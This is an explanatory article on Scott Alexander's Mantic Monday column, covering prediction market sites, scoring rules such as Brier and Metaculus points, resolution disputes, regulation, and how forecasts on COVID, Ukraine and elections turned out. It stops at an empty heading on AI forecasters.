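# Mantic Monday: Scott Alexander's reviews of prediction markets and AI forecasts

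## What the column was and how to read a forecast

Mantic Monday is an occasional column about forecasting on Astral Codex Ten, the blog of Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist and essayist who writes under that pen name. Its main subject is prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if some event happens, so a reader can take a contract's price as the probability of the event. Alexander has also used the column to cover a site that collects forecasts without trading, grade his own predictions, and follow what forecasters expected of artificial intelligence.

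The column first appeared on Astral Codex Ten as *Metaculus Monday* on 1 February 2021, in the blog's first weeks. Alexander thought that prediction markets often matched or beat official sources, and he blamed American gambling law for their poor state. He said he wanted to raise awareness of them by reporting each week how they had done and what they now predicted. He named the column after the forecasting site Metaculus because he thought its team most deserved the publicity. Nearly all of the first edition was about the coronavirus. For instance, 440,000 Americans had died by then, and Metaculus users expected the total to reach almost 690,000 by the end of 2021.

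The name lasted two editions. Early on Tuesday 23 February, and a day late, Alexander published *Mantic Monday: Judging April COVID Predictions*, explaining that the column had outgrown Metaculus and that "mantic" is an obscure word for "oracular". (The new preview picture was a mantis.)

The weekly news didn't last much longer. In an open thread of 21 March 2021, Alexander admitted that he had meant to round up market news but had got caught up in bigger questions, and he sent readers to another writer for the round-up. Of that month's editions, *Mantic Monday: Scoring Rule Controversy* is largely about whether Metaculus rewarded the wrong behaviour and how anyone could run a market on an event a century away, while *Mantic Matt Y* compares the forecasts of the pundit Matthew Yglesias with those of Metaculus users. Later editions also took up bigger questions. *Mantic Monday 12/4/23* (2023)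 uses a chaotic market on the reasons for Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI to explain why "why" questions make bad markets, and *Mantic Monday 5/13/24* (2024) opens with a proposed federal rule against betting on events.

The column also had no regular schedule. Astral Codex Ten's *Sitemap* (2021) lists fourteen editions for that year, seven of them by the end of April, then one in June, one in July and no more until November. In April 2022 Alexander tried to keep the blog's nerdier material to Mondays, with a "Machine Alignment Monday" for AI alongside the forecasting column, so that less interested readers would know how much of it to expect. The *Sitemap* for 2024 lists six editions, the last of which, "Judgment Day", appeared around the presidential election.

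*Mantic Monday: The Monkey's Paw Curls*, from January 2026, is more an assessment of prediction markets than a news roundup. Monthly trading had grown from millions of dollars to billions, much of it on sport, and Alexander asked why markets that now gave good probabilities on world events had not changed society as he once said they would. *Mantic Monday: Groundhog Day*, from 2 March 2026, returned to the news, covering the Pentagon's move against the AI company Anthropic, the midterm elections and the war in Iran. It appears to be the latest edition. The blog's list for 2026 shows no other up to mid-April, and Alexander's forecasting posts later that year, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* in July and *The AI Forecasting Agenda* in November, do not use the Mantic Monday title.

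### The sites behind the numbers

Most of the column's numbers came from a few sites, which differed a lot in who could take part and what a good forecaster could gain.

Alexander guessed that most prediction market users in 2021 were on PredictIt. A special arrangement with the US government let the site run a limited number of markets, mostly on American politics, as long as bets stayed small. Winnings were small but paid in real money.

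Augur had no such permission, but in theory it didn't need any, because it ran on the Ethereum blockchain without a central operator. Anyone with cryptocurrency could bet real money or open a market. In practice, the software barely worked. Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, made $50,000 there by betting against Donald Trump in 2020, but Alexander remarked that you more or less had to be Buterin to manage it.

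Metaculus collects forecasts without any trading. Anyone can sign up and enter a probability or, for a date or quantity, a curve of probabilities. The site scores each forecast in points and publishes the combined forecast as its "community prediction". Forecasters compete for points and standing, and occasionally for prizes.

Polymarket takes real money in the form of a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar. When Alexander introduced it in *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), its traders gave Trump a 6% chance of being president again by the end of March. He tried to bet against this, but two days later his money still had not arrived. In January 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American derivatives regulator, fined the company $1.4 million. In *Open Thread 211*, the next month, Alexander passed on the company's message that it was still open for real-money trading outside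 the US. By January 2026 the company was moving back into the US.

Kalshi, by contrast, first got federal approval as an exchange for trading on the outcomes of events. It had not yet opened when Alexander described it in February 2021, but it planned to let customers put up to $25,000 into a contract, about thirty times what existing markets allowed. By January 2026, sports made up 81% of its monthly trading volume.

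Manifold opened in February 2022 and uses play money, a site currency that users cannot freely cash out. Newcomers started with $1,000 of it. Anyone can create a market on anything (an early one was about whether a group house on Alexander's street would fix its backyard), and the market's creator also judges the outcome. Good forecasters gain a bigger balance and some reputation.

Alexander had written that a really useful market would use real money, be easy to use, and let anybody create a question. Two readers, Gustavo Lacerda and Nuño Sempere, drew this as a cube and named it after him, and he printed it in *Mantic Monday: Ukraine Cube Manifold* (2022). No site had all three features. Augur used real money and let anybody create a question, but it was close to unusable. Polymarket used real money and was easy to use, but its staff chose the questions. Manifold was easy to use and let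 anybody create a question, but it didn't use real money.

### Alexander's stake in the subject

Manifold got its first name, as well as publicity, from the column. Its founders, James Grugett, Stephen Grugett and Austin Chen, called it Mantic Markets, then changed the name so that the column could stay impartial. Alexander's grant programme, ACX Grants, also gave them $20,000 at the end of 2021, half of what it spent on forecasting in a $1.55 million round. Readers of his praise for the site should know about the grant, which he disclosed by labelling Manifold a grant recipient when he announced its launch. He also criticised the site. In the edition with the cube, he praises Manifold warmly but, a few lines later, calls its biggest market, on a Russian invasion of Ukraine, plainly wrong.

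(Mantic, a London company that builds AI forecasters, is a different thing from both the column and Manifold. Its bot competes on Metaculus as manticAI.)

It is hard to tell how far the column's influence reached beyond this circle. Alexander's readers have an annual forecasting contest, which Metaculus hosted in 2025 with questions he had chosen and $10,000 in prizes. He was open about favoring prediction markets. By January 2026 he was publicly wondering how much blame he deserved, since the markets he had championed had turned out to be a way to bring in sports gambling.

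### Reading a forecast

Suppose a contract pays $1 if Ali Khamenei, then Iran's Supreme Leader, loses power by the end of January 2026, and that it costs 20 cents. Those were roughly the odds Alexander quoted that month, from a market with about $6 million in it. A trader who thinks the true chance is 30% expects to get back 30 cents for every 20 spent, and so buys, which pushes the price up. A trader who thinks it is 10% bets the other way and pushes it down. The price comes to rest where neither side sees an easy profit, and that is the reason for reading 20 cents as 20%. (Fees, betting limits and thin trading can all spoil the reading.)

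Traders can profit before a question is settled by selling their contracts. In Alexander's example, someone pays 50 cents for a contract on global temperatures rising by two degrees between 2021 and 2121. After ten years of fast warming, other people will pay 80 cents for it, so the first buyer can sell at a 30-cent profit ninety years before the contract ends.

When a question is about a date or an amount, the forecast spreads probability over many possible answers. The column usually gave the median and the middle half of that spread. In February 2021, the Metaculus forecast for the first AI system to pass a set of four tests had a median of 2036 and a middle half running from 2029 to 2059. Forecasters collectively put even odds on the date falling before 2036, with a quarter of the probability before 2029 and a quarter after 2059. The range matters as much as the median because it runs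 from seven years before the median to 23 years after, which shows that forecasters thought a long delay quite possible. Extreme answers also affect the median less than the average. For the dates 2029, 2031, 2036, 2050 and 2100, the median is 2036 and the average is 2049.

To interpret these numbers, readers need the resolution criteria, the written rules that decide how a question comes out. In March 2026 forecasters were estimating the chance that Iran would close the Strait of Hormuz. Under the rules Alexander reported, closure meant that a seven-day average of traffic fell below 20% of its usual level. If 100 ships normally pass in a day, an average of 19 makes the answer yes and an average of 21 makes it no, although the difference would hardly matter to a shipping company. A forecast can also reflect a detail of the rules more than the event in the question. The Foresight Exchange,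 a market dating from 1996, had a contract on whether the US government would collapse by 2025, and in early 2021 it still stood at 20%. Alexander guessed that traders were mostly betting on gold, because one of the listed signs of collapse was a gold price of $2,500 an ounce and gold was already at $1,700.

Judging a forecaster takes many questions, because a single outcome can hardly refute a 20% forecast. One test is calibration. If someone gives 70% to each of twenty events, about fourteen of them should happen. If only ten do, the forecaster was overconfident, and if eighteen do, underconfident. Alexander used his yearly lists of predictions to test his own calibration. In *Mantic Monday: Predictions For 2021* he explained that he was checking how well he could tell what he knew, not claiming to be an expert.

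Counting correct predictions is a much worse test. In the Groundhog Day edition, Alexander looked into Staten Island Chuck, a groundhog with an 85% success rate at predicting the end of winter. Chuck had predicted an early spring 25 times out of 31. If early springs are common on Staten Island, predicting one most years is enough to explain his record.

Calibration has a similar weakness, since a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated by giving the long-run average every time. The Brier score partly corrects for this. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over all the questions, and lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Forecasting 50% on every question scores 0.25.

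Under this rule, forecasters also get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance, and reports 70%, has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Exaggerating to 90% raises the expected score to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse. In general, if the forecaster believes *p* and reports *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which is smallest when *q* equals *p*. Statisticians call a rule with this property "proper".

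The log score is also proper, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. It is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes it as the basis of all the site's scores. When Alexander graded his April 2020 predictions, he shifted the scale so that a 50% prediction scored zero. With natural logarithms, a correct 90% prediction then scores about 0.59 and a wrong one about -1.61, so one wrong prediction cancels nearly three correct ones. A perfect score on his twenty questions would have been about 14.

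From the start, Alexander was most excited by conditional forecasts, which predict one event on the assumption that another happens. In September 2020 Metaculus posted two questions on how many Americans would die of COVID in 2021, one assuming the US allowed human challenge trials and the other assuming it didn't. In these trials, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. The forecasts were 295,000 deaths with the trials allowed and 343,000 without. In the first edition of the column, Alexander took the gap to mean that the trials would save about 50,000 lives, and thought this was a good reason to hold them. The US never held the trials, so nobody could check the forecast of 295,000.

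That reading has a deeper problem, which Alexander worked through in January 2026. A conditional forecast describes what tends to accompany a choice, which may differ from what the choice causes. In his example, Democrats would always add three percentage points more to economic growth than Republicans. There is also a 25% chance that somebody strikes oil before the election. Oil would raise growth by five points whoever wins, and it would please voters enough to give the Republicans in office a 90% chance of re-election. Without oil, the race is even. Because most of the outcomes with oil are also Republican wins, expected growth is about 5.3% given a Democratic win and 3.9% given a Republican one. Even though every trader in the example reasons correctly, the gap is 1.4 points, less than half the true effect.

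He proposed adding a second pair of markets, in which people bet on what the first pair's prices will be on the eve of the election. By then everyone will know whether there is oil. If there is, the two prices will be 10% and 7%, and if there isn't, they will be 5% and 2%. Weighting these by the 25% chance of oil gives 6.25% and 3.25%, which recovers the full three-point difference. This works only for causes that are known by election eve. If the economy were improving in a way that voters felt but no statistic yet showed, the bias would return.

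## How money, points and rules shaped the numbers

A market's price is a good probability estimate only if people who see that it is wrong can bet against it and have enough reason to do so. Alexander soon found wrong prices that traders either could not correct or had not bothered to.

### What it costs to correct a price

In a February 2021 post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander took Polymarket's 6% chance of Donald Trump returning to the presidency by 31 March as a sign that something had gone wrong with the market. A contract that paid $1 if Trump did not return cost 94 cents, so a buyer could earn at most 6 cents, a 6.4% profit.

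That is a very good return for 51 days (about 56% a year, if a trader could keep repeating it), so the wait can't explain the price. But getting money onto the site was difficult. Polymarket's app asked Alexander for a security code that never arrived. He then bought the site's cryptocurrency on Coinbase, an exchange, and sent it over, paying Ethereum's transaction fees and joining a long queue for the service that credits deposits. If all this costs $20, someone who bets $100 and wins $6.38 ends up almost $14 poorer, and only a bet of more than about $313 makes a profit. Alexander wondered whether the price had not moved because everyone was having the same problems.

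Manifold users could deposit easily, but they had little reason to make bets that took years to resolve. In February 2022 they gave the actor Dwayne Johnson a 15% chance of winning the 2024 presidential election. A bet of $85 in play money against him would return $100, a gain of 17.6% over nearly three years, or about 5.6% a year. A newcomer who bet the whole starting balance of $1,000 would have made $176 by the end of 2024, with nothing left to bet in the meantime. Alexander explained on Astral Codex Ten that the silly price lasts because nobody wants to tie up a small balance for that long.

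This gives a rough limit on how wrong a price can be before anyone has a reason to fix it. If traders want a yearly return of *r* and the question settles in *t* years, the price of an impossible event can be as high as 1 − 1/(1 + *r*)^*t*. At 10% a year, that is 1.3% for a question that settles in 51 days and 25% for one that settles in three years, so a low price on a distant event may mean very little.

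Prediction markets on questions a century away have to compete with the stock market for traders' money. Alexander discussed keeping the stakes in an index fund and paying the winner the growth as well, but he was not convinced by this remedy. At 5% a year, money grows 131-fold in a hundred years. A trader who also corrects a 5% mispricing ends up with 138 times the stake, while an investor who finds stocks growing at 6% ends up with 339 times. This comparison is a little unfair to prediction markets, since beating the stock market by a point a year for a century is much harder than spotting one bad price. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander guessed that prediction markets would be much less reliable beyond a few decades.

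### The dispute over Metaculus points

Metaculus forecasters don't have to lock up money, but the site's points created a different problem. Zvi Mowshowitz had thought of using Metaculus forecasts in his weekly roundup of coronavirus news until he saw how the site scored them. He and another blogger, Ross Rheingans-Yoo, agreed that the scoring rule was proper but objected that it gave people bad incentives in choosing which questions to answer and how hard to think about them. A forecaster could gain points on some questions whichever way they turned out, whereas a bettor on PredictIt makes money only by knowing better than the other bettors.

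Metaculus gave each forecast a score of *a* × *L* + *b* × *B*. *L* compares the forecast with a coin flip. It is log₂(*p*/0.5), where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so a 50% forecast gets zero. *B* is the average result of imaginary bets against every other forecaster on the question. If another forecaster gave the event a probability of *q* and you gave a higher one, you gain 2(1 − *q*) when the event happens and lose 2*q* when it doesn't. Giving a lower probability reverses the signs.

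The weights grew with the number of forecasters, *N*. In March 2021, *a* was 30 + 10 log₂(1 + *N*/30) and *b* was 20 log₂(1 + *N*/30). The site averaged the score over the life of the question and added a 50% bonus at the close.

On a question with 30 forecasters, *a* is 40 and *b* is 20. Suppose half the crowd says 30%, half says 70%, and you say 50% throughout. Your *L* is zero. If the event happens, you win 1.4 from each person at 30% and lose 0.6 to each person at 70%, for an average of +0.4. If it doesn't, the amounts are reversed and the average is the same. Forecasting between the two groups therefore earns you 8 points either way, or 12 with the bonus.

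Suppose someone studies the question for an hour and correctly concludes that the chance is 90%. That forecast earns 81 points if the event happens and loses 169 if it doesn't, for an average of 56. Copying the middle of the crowd on five such questions earns 60 points and takes about a minute.

Alexander put the complaint more strongly than the formula supports. He wrote that picking random numbers on a thousand questions would earn more points than researching one question for an hour, and that some forecasts gained points even if they were "maximally wrong". In the example above, random forecasts between 1% and 99% would lose nearly 20 points per question on average, and a 99% forecast that failed would lose 369. The low-effort way to earn points was to copy other people's forecasts.

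Anthony Aguirre, a founder of Metaculus, defended the rule in *A primer on the Metaculus scoring rule* (Aguirre, 2021). As Alexander summarised it, Aguirre argued that the site is more useful when people make more predictions, so it gives them a few points for taking part and many more for being right. People who only want points do best by repeating the existing forecast, which leaves it unchanged. Aguirre's side accepted that these copies make a forecast look more certain than it is, since a thousand people all seem to have independently arrived at exactly 35.8%.

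This argument defends the published number well when there is no news. It is weaker when news breaks, because people who copied a forecast without much interest in the question may not return to update it, and their old answers slow the change in the combined forecast. Metaculus reduces the problem by giving recent forecasts more weight. Alexander was somewhat reassured about accuracy but still felt less like taking part, because his careful guesses would earn less than a boring strategy he was never going to follow.

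In November 2023 Metaculus replaced points with two scores. The Baseline score compares a forecast with chance, and the site adds it up across questions, so people who answer a lot of questions do well. The Peer score compares a forecast with everyone else's on the same question, and the forecasters' scores on that question sum to zero. It is 100 times the difference between the log of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome and the average of the other forecasters' logs for that outcome.

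In the same example, the person who stays at 50% still gains about 9 Peer points either way, but the researcher now averages about 46. Because the Peer leaderboard ranks people by their average, copying a thousand forecasts no longer beats doing good work. In early trials of a plain average, the top places went to lucky people who had forecast on fewer than five questions, so Metaculus treats anyone with fewer than 40 questions as having scored zero on the missing ones.

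Forecasters can still gain points under the Baseline score by copying the community prediction. Christian Williams of Metaculus acknowledged this when a user asked, but said the site hides that prediction when a question opens, usually for two or three days, so that early forecasters can't copy it.

### Who writes the question and who settles it

The three features of the Alexander Cube (real money, ease of use, and questions anyone can create) were hard to combine in practice. Nobody had built a usable front end for Augur's contracts. Polymarket let only its staff write questions because it worried about disputes over results. Manifold could not use real money because, as a centralised American company, it had to obey gambling law.

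Letting anybody write questions also raises the problem of who judges them. On Manifold, where the creator decides, traders have no remedy if the creator cheats. Strictly speaking, a Manifold price is a forecast of what one person will announce. Some users made a virtue of this. One asked whether he would come to believe that 13177 is a prime number, and traders who could check pushed the market to 97%. (It is prime.)

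The big real-money sites have the same problem with more at stake. At Kalshi, a staff member decides. Polymarket leaves disputed cases to a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA, who put up coins when they vote. Voters on the losing side forfeit coins to the winners, so everyone tries to vote with the majority, which they would naturally expect to choose the true answer. Holders also want people to keep trusting the system, because otherwise their coins lose value.

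Polymarket's system of settling questions by vote usually works. Alexander described only one real breakdown in a January 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten. It concerned a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States. The voters had already decided that an apparent agreement in February 2025 didn't count. In March, traders holding "yes" waited until Polymarket's staff were out of the office and few people were voting, then called for a new vote. An employee recommended "no" with two minutes left, which was too late to change the result, so Polymarket switched its recommendation to "yes", and "yes" won with 99%.

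More often the problem is the wording of the question. Traders bet over $100 million on whether Volodymyr Zelensky would wear a suit, then argued about whether a particular jacket counted as one. In January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, but Polymarket ruled that this was not an "invasion" because its rules required an attempt to control territory. A trader who predicted the raid could therefore have lost money by betting on an invasion.

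### The boom

For most of the column's run, the law kept these markets small. The CFTC had to review most event contracts case by case, and exchanges listed about five new ones a year until 2020, then 131 in 2021. In May 2024 the agency proposed to treat elections and awards as a kind of gaming and prohibit contracts on them by default. Alexander expected Kalshi to suffer most, and wrote "RIP Kalshi" in *Mantic Monday 5/13/24*. The same edition covered Manifold's plan to get around gambling law with a "sweepstakes", in which customers buy points, receive tokens as a bonus, bet the tokens and exchange their winnings for cash.

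Kalshi survived, and by January 2026 it was settling close to 5,000 markets a month, while Polymarket was settling about 1,000. Sport made up 81% of Kalshi's volume and only 37% of Polymarket's, though Polymarket's other volume included a $686,000 market on how often Elon Musk would tweet that week. Alexander thought regulation explained the difference. American regulators tolerated bets on sport but disliked bets on war, and Polymarket had been operating offshore.

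Alexander had no complaint about the prices on world events, and the 20% chance of Ali Khamenei losing power helped him put the protests in Iran in context. His guesses about why such prices had had so little effect included that journalists might not have caught on, and that a move from 20% to 40% might not alter many decisions.

His most convincing suggestion is that the sites post the wrong questions. When he listed the forecasts that important disagreements depend on, such as whether selling chips to China would help it win the AI race, he found that many were about the distant future, conditional or hard to settle. Markets handle these questions worst. Unlike a football match, which ends in an afternoon with a score everyone agrees on, a distant question ties up money, a conditional one can be called off, and a vague one can lead to a dispute over the result.

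Trading kept growing despite this. Gayed (2026), in *The CFTC Made Prediction Markets Permanent. Now Every Trader Gets a File*, put it at $120.7 billion a month by November. Manifold told Alexander that it would not add real money because Kalshi and Polymarket already dominated, and Polymarket still would not let users write questions.

### Insiders, manipulators and the case against money

Justin Wolfers, an economist who had helped make the academic case for freeing prediction markets, regretted the result in *I Championed Prediction Markets. Look What They’ve Become* (2026), in his newsletter Platypus Economics. He estimated that about 90% of the money on Kalshi and Polymarket was on sport. He also described a White House teleprompter operator who made about $100,000 on Kalshi by betting on which words the president would say, while scrolling those words onto the screen.

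Alexander had thought in January that insider trading hurts other traders but helps anyone who just wants to know the answer. For example, twelve hours before the announcement of the 2025 Nobel Peace Prize, a large bet moved María Corina Machado's odds from 4% to 73%, and she won. The trader had apparently found a draft of the announcement on the Nobel website, so anyone watching the price learned the news early.

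Wolfers worried that if the person on the other side of a bet may already know the answer, ordinary traders have good reason to stay away, and a market can stop working altogether. Both arguments can be true, because an insider improves the price at the moment of trading, but the fear of insiders can make it worse in the weeks before, when nobody has inside information and the market depends on people willing to do research.

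Manipulation is harder to defend, because it changes the answer to fit the bet. Polymarket ran a market on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad, to be settled by the Institute for the Study of War's maps. Hours before the deadline, someone altered the map to show the town as captured. Polymarket paid out on "yes", the false advance disappeared from the map, and the institute dismissed a member of staff. The final price matched the ruling but was wrong about the war. Alexander replied to such stories that a few failures among thousands of markets a month are no surprise. That is reasonable for the average market, but less reassuring for one that depends on a single source that one employee can edit.

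American regulators responded late in 2026. By October the Securities and Exchange Commission was watching the markets for insider trading and fraud (Stephanie, *SEC eyes enforcement action over prediction market insider trading*, 2026). A new CFTC rule makes exchanges collect data on traders' identities, with reporting due to start on 29 January 2027 (Tupikova, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*, 2026). On 4 December the CFTC also approved a rule on how it will judge contracts involving war, terrorism, gaming or unlawful acts (CoinLab, *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets*, 2026).

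Emile Servan-Schreiber, who has run play-money markets for 25 years, thinks prediction markets never needed real money. In *Prediction markets can work without money on the line* (2026), he recalls betting Wolfers a bottle of wine on the question. They compared his play-money site, NewsFutures, with TradeSports, a real-money exchange, over more than 200 American football games, and entered both in a contest against 1,947 individual forecasters. NewsFutures finished sixth and TradeSports eighth, and Wolfers sent him the wine.

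Servan-Schreiber's later play-money market, Hypermind, also did better than two real-money markets on four political surprises of 2016 and 2017, including Brexit and Trump's election. On average it was 16% more accurate than PredictIt and 17% more accurate than Betfair, a large British betting exchange. He argues that when everyone starts with the same balance, traders can gain influence only by being right repeatedly, whereas on a real-money site a rich trader with poor judgment can move the price.

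He has an interest in the answer, and four political events are a small sample. The football result is better evidence, but its questions settled within days, so nobody had to tie up a balance for long. It doesn't show that play money can produce accurate odds for an election three years away, the kind of market in which Manifold's traders left Dwayne Johnson at 15%.

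## How accurate the forecasts proved to be

Most of the forecasts the column reported have now passed their deadlines. The coronavirus forecasts in its first edition were too optimistic about some things and too pessimistic about others.

### Coronavirus in 2021

Metaculus users expected almost 690,000 Americans to have died of COVID-19 by the end of 2021. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander predicted perhaps 750,000. The reported total was about 825,000. A fairer comparison excludes the 440,000 people who had already died by February. About 385,000 more died after that, while Metaculus users had expected 250,000 and Alexander 310,000. He had worried about new variants and vaccine refusal, and both occurred that year.

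He had also noticed that the crowd's estimate, which started near 500,000 in December, was still rising a little every day. That is a bad sign, because forecasters who can tell that their estimate will be higher next week should raise it today.

Metaculus users expected officials to announce around 19 May that any adult could get a vaccine, but every state had opened vaccination to all adults by 19 April. Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, had said this could happen as early as April. Users also expected half the population to be fully vaccinated by June, but that took until early August. Alexander was more pessimistic about this because only about half of Americans wanted the vaccine straight away. Users seem to have underestimated vaccine supply and overestimated demand.

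Forecasters gave a 37% chance that a new variant able to infect immune people would cause more than ten million infections by the end of 2021. Alexander complained that the rules didn't say how easily the variant had to infect them. The Delta variant then infected far more than ten million people, some of them vaccinated, so whether this happened depends on how you read the rules.

Only the half of the forecast that assumed no human challenge trials could be tested. Metaculus users had expected 343,000 American deaths in 2021 without the trials, and more than 450,000 people died. That error is over twice as large as the 48,000 lives that the trials were forecast to save. The same mistake could have lowered both death forecasts equally, so the estimate of 48,000 may still be right, but the size of the error is a reason to doubt its precision.

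Even if both halves of the forecast had been perfectly accurate, they would not have shown that the trials saved lives, because a government willing to infect volunteers in 2020 might also have approved vaccines faster and bought more doses.

### The invasion of Ukraine

On 14 February 2022, ten days before Russia's full-scale invasion, Alexander compared the odds of an invasion on several sites. The Brier scores below assume that the attack met each site's definition and happened by its deadline.

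| Site | Chance of invasion | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Main sites, highest | 60% | 0.16 |
| Main sites, lowest | 48% | 0.27 |
| Futuur | 47% | 0.28 |
| Manifold | 36% | 0.41 |
| Insight Prediction | 22% | 0.61 |

Alexander thought that different wordings and definitions of "invasion" justified the spread among the main sites, so the forecasts in the first two rows may not be for the same question. He did not offer this explanation for Manifold's price. On Astral Codex Ten, he wrote that he had spent play money to correct it, but it quickly moved back. Insight Prediction, a new site that claimed to have $93,000 invested, puzzled him so much that he stayed away. Anyone who bought there at 22 cents would have more than quadrupled their money.

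One event can't show that Manifold was a bad forecaster and the main sites were good ones. Suppose you start out thinking the true chance of an invasion was equally likely to be 60% or 36%. An invasion is more likely if the chance was 60%, by a ratio of 60 to 36, so seeing one raises your belief in the 60% figure from 50% to 62.5%. If the alternative is Insight's 22%, your belief still rises only to 73%.

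Play money doesn't fully explain Manifold's number either, because its traders could move quickly when they believed the news. When news broke in October 2022 that Elon Musk would go ahead with buying Twitter, they began to react about 12 minutes after the first press report Alexander could find and finished adjusting half an hour later.

The forecasts for the war itself were too favourable to Russia. If Russia invaded, forecasters gave it an 80% chance of taking Mariupol, 66% for Kharkiv and about 30% each for Kyiv and Odessa. These probabilities add up to about two captured cities, but Russia took only Mariupol, in May. Assuming the deadline was after Mariupol's capture, the average Brier score is 0.16, better than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time. Most of the error comes from Kharkiv. The four results are hardly independent, though, because an army that fails at Kyiv has probably misjudged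 the whole campaign.

In October 2022, amid fears of nuclear war, Samotsvety, a team of leading forecasters, put the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a year at 16%. Metaculus users gave 7% for roughly the same period. Russia did not use one. The Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.026 for Samotsvety and 0.005 for Metaculus. Metaculus did better, but a good score on one question about a rare disaster is almost no evidence of skill, since anyone who said 0% without thinking would have beaten both.

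### Elections

Elections look like a better test, since they produce many results at once. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 10/17/22* (2022), Alexander compared the chances that poll-based statistical models and forecasting sites gave Republicans of winning the Senate. *The Economist*'s model gave them 22%, FiveThirtyEight's 34% and RaceToTheWH's 37%. The forecasting sites all gave higher estimates, from about 39% on Manifold to 51% on PredictIt. A reasonable argument for the higher estimates was that polls in 2020 had overestimated Joe Biden's support by about four points and might be overestimating Democrats again. Alexander's own estimate was 47%.

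Democrats kept the Senate in 2022. On that forecast, where lower scores are better, *The Economist* scored 0.05, FiveThirtyEight 0.12, Manifold 0.15, Alexander 0.22 and PredictIt 0.26. Correcting for the previous election's polling error had made the forecasts less accurate.

Jeremiah Johnson, writing in *Asterisk Magazine*, argued more broadly against the markets, citing a ranking of election forecasters in which the two real-money markets came fourth and sixth. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 1/29/24* (2024), Alexander accepted most of Johnson's argument but was encouraged that Metaculus had beaten FiveThirtyEight and that Manifold had beaten the real-money sites. He defended the markets as an immature technology, like solar power in 1990, that should improve as it grew. He later added a correction from Maxim Lott, who said that the problem was specific to 2022 and that the markets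 had tied with FiveThirtyEight over a longer period.

Lott's correction matters because polling errors on a single election night are correlated across races. If polls are off by three points nationally, they are off in the same direction in many states, so whoever guessed that direction gets dozens of questions right at once.

Some of Johnson's other evidence doesn't depend on luck. In 2020 betting sites had Joe Biden as the favourite in every swing state but Donald Trump as the favourite overall, which was inconsistent regardless of the result. Long after the result was known, PredictIt still gave Trump about a 9% chance of winning. Johnson blamed fans betting on their own side, and limits of $850 that left professionals little reason to correct the prices.

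In the same edition, Alexander wrote that he thought the real odds were even and that buying Biden on Polymarket would be profitable on average. Polymarket favoured Trump at the time, while Metaculus was at 50–50. Biden withdrew that July, so anyone who bought and held would have lost the whole stake, though one losing bet doesn't show that Alexander's estimate was wrong.

The argument came to a head in November 2024. Just before the vote, Polymarket gave Trump 60%, while Metaculus, Manifold and the statistician Nate Silver were near 50%. Trump won, and many people took this as a triumph for real money. In Astral Codex Ten's *Congrats To Polymarket, But I Still Think They Were Mispriced*, Alexander replied that it was almost no evidence at all. If you start with even odds between the two numbers, the calculation is

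0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.545,

so Trump's win raises your belief in the 60% from 50% to 54.5%. Alexander had been 90% sure that Metaculus was closer to the truth, and he came down to 88%.

By the same arithmetic, presidential elections are too infrequent to settle this. Suppose the true probability is 60% every time, as Polymarket says, while Metaculus says 50%. It would take about 146 elections on average, or nearly six centuries, to become 95% sure that Polymarket was right.

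The dispute was about what to believe before the election. Alexander pointed to the 2022 results and to a French trader known as Theo, who bet between $30 million and $75 million on Trump. Polymarket had usually been about four points more favourable to Trump than Metaculus, and the gap reached 13 points at the height of Theo's betting. Alexander thought Trump's price would have been about 54% without Theo. Cancelling out his bet would take at least 15,000 people betting $2,000 each, and Alexander didn't believe that many people knew about Polymarket, could handle cryptocurrency and were willing to take the risk.

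Peter McCluskey, a trader, accepted the arithmetic but disputed the starting point. In Bayesian Investor's *Markets and the Election* (2024), he argued that the price also reflected everyone who could have bet against Theo and chose not to. He himself could easily have bet a five- or six-figure sum on Kamala Harris through Interactive Brokers, a mainstream brokerage, but he saw little reason to think Theo was more biased than the people who put the odds at 50%. Interactive Brokers reported $560 million in election contracts and Kalshi had almost $400 million, so there was enough money in these markets to offset much of Theo's bet.

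McCluskey has the stronger argument about access, since the obstacles Alexander described applied to Polymarket and not to every real-money market. But his own decision not to trade is weak support for 60%. If thousands of traders can't tell whether 50% or 60% is right, they will leave the price alone, and it will stay wherever the last confident rich person left it. McCluskey also noticed that Trump traded about five points higher in Manifold's sweepstakes currency than in its play money. Both markets were on the same site, so the difference presumably came from the kind of stake and the people it attracted.

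### Crowds against individuals

Long records like Metaculus's are more informative than famous events. According to Metaculus, its community prediction has an average Peer score of 14.8. On a yes-or-no question, that is equivalent to giving the actual outcome a probability about 16% higher than a typical competitor's, such as roughly 35% when the competitor gives 30%. The community prediction has also ranked in the site's top ten over every two-year period since 2016. A few individuals beat it in any given period, but it is hard to know in advance which ones will.

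Alexander's annual prediction contests also tested accuracy. For 2022, his readers, Metaculus, Manifold and Zvi Mowshowitz all answered the same questions, so that Alexander could compare one very smart person, Mowshowitz, with several kinds of crowd. Astral Codex Ten reported in 2024 that Metaculus had outperformed Manifold in the contest. This agrees with the 2022 election results and with a poll in which Manifold's own users rated Metaculus as more accurate.

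Crowds can still be easy to beat. Jake Gloudemans, who described himself as new to forecasting, won Metaculus's Quarterly Cup. He also turned 500 units of Manifold's currency into 8,500 in three months while deliberately doing no research. He wondered whether the sites were just full of people who were terrible at predicting things. Alexander replied that when you are good at something, it feels as if everyone else is inexplicably bad at it.

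### AI forecasters

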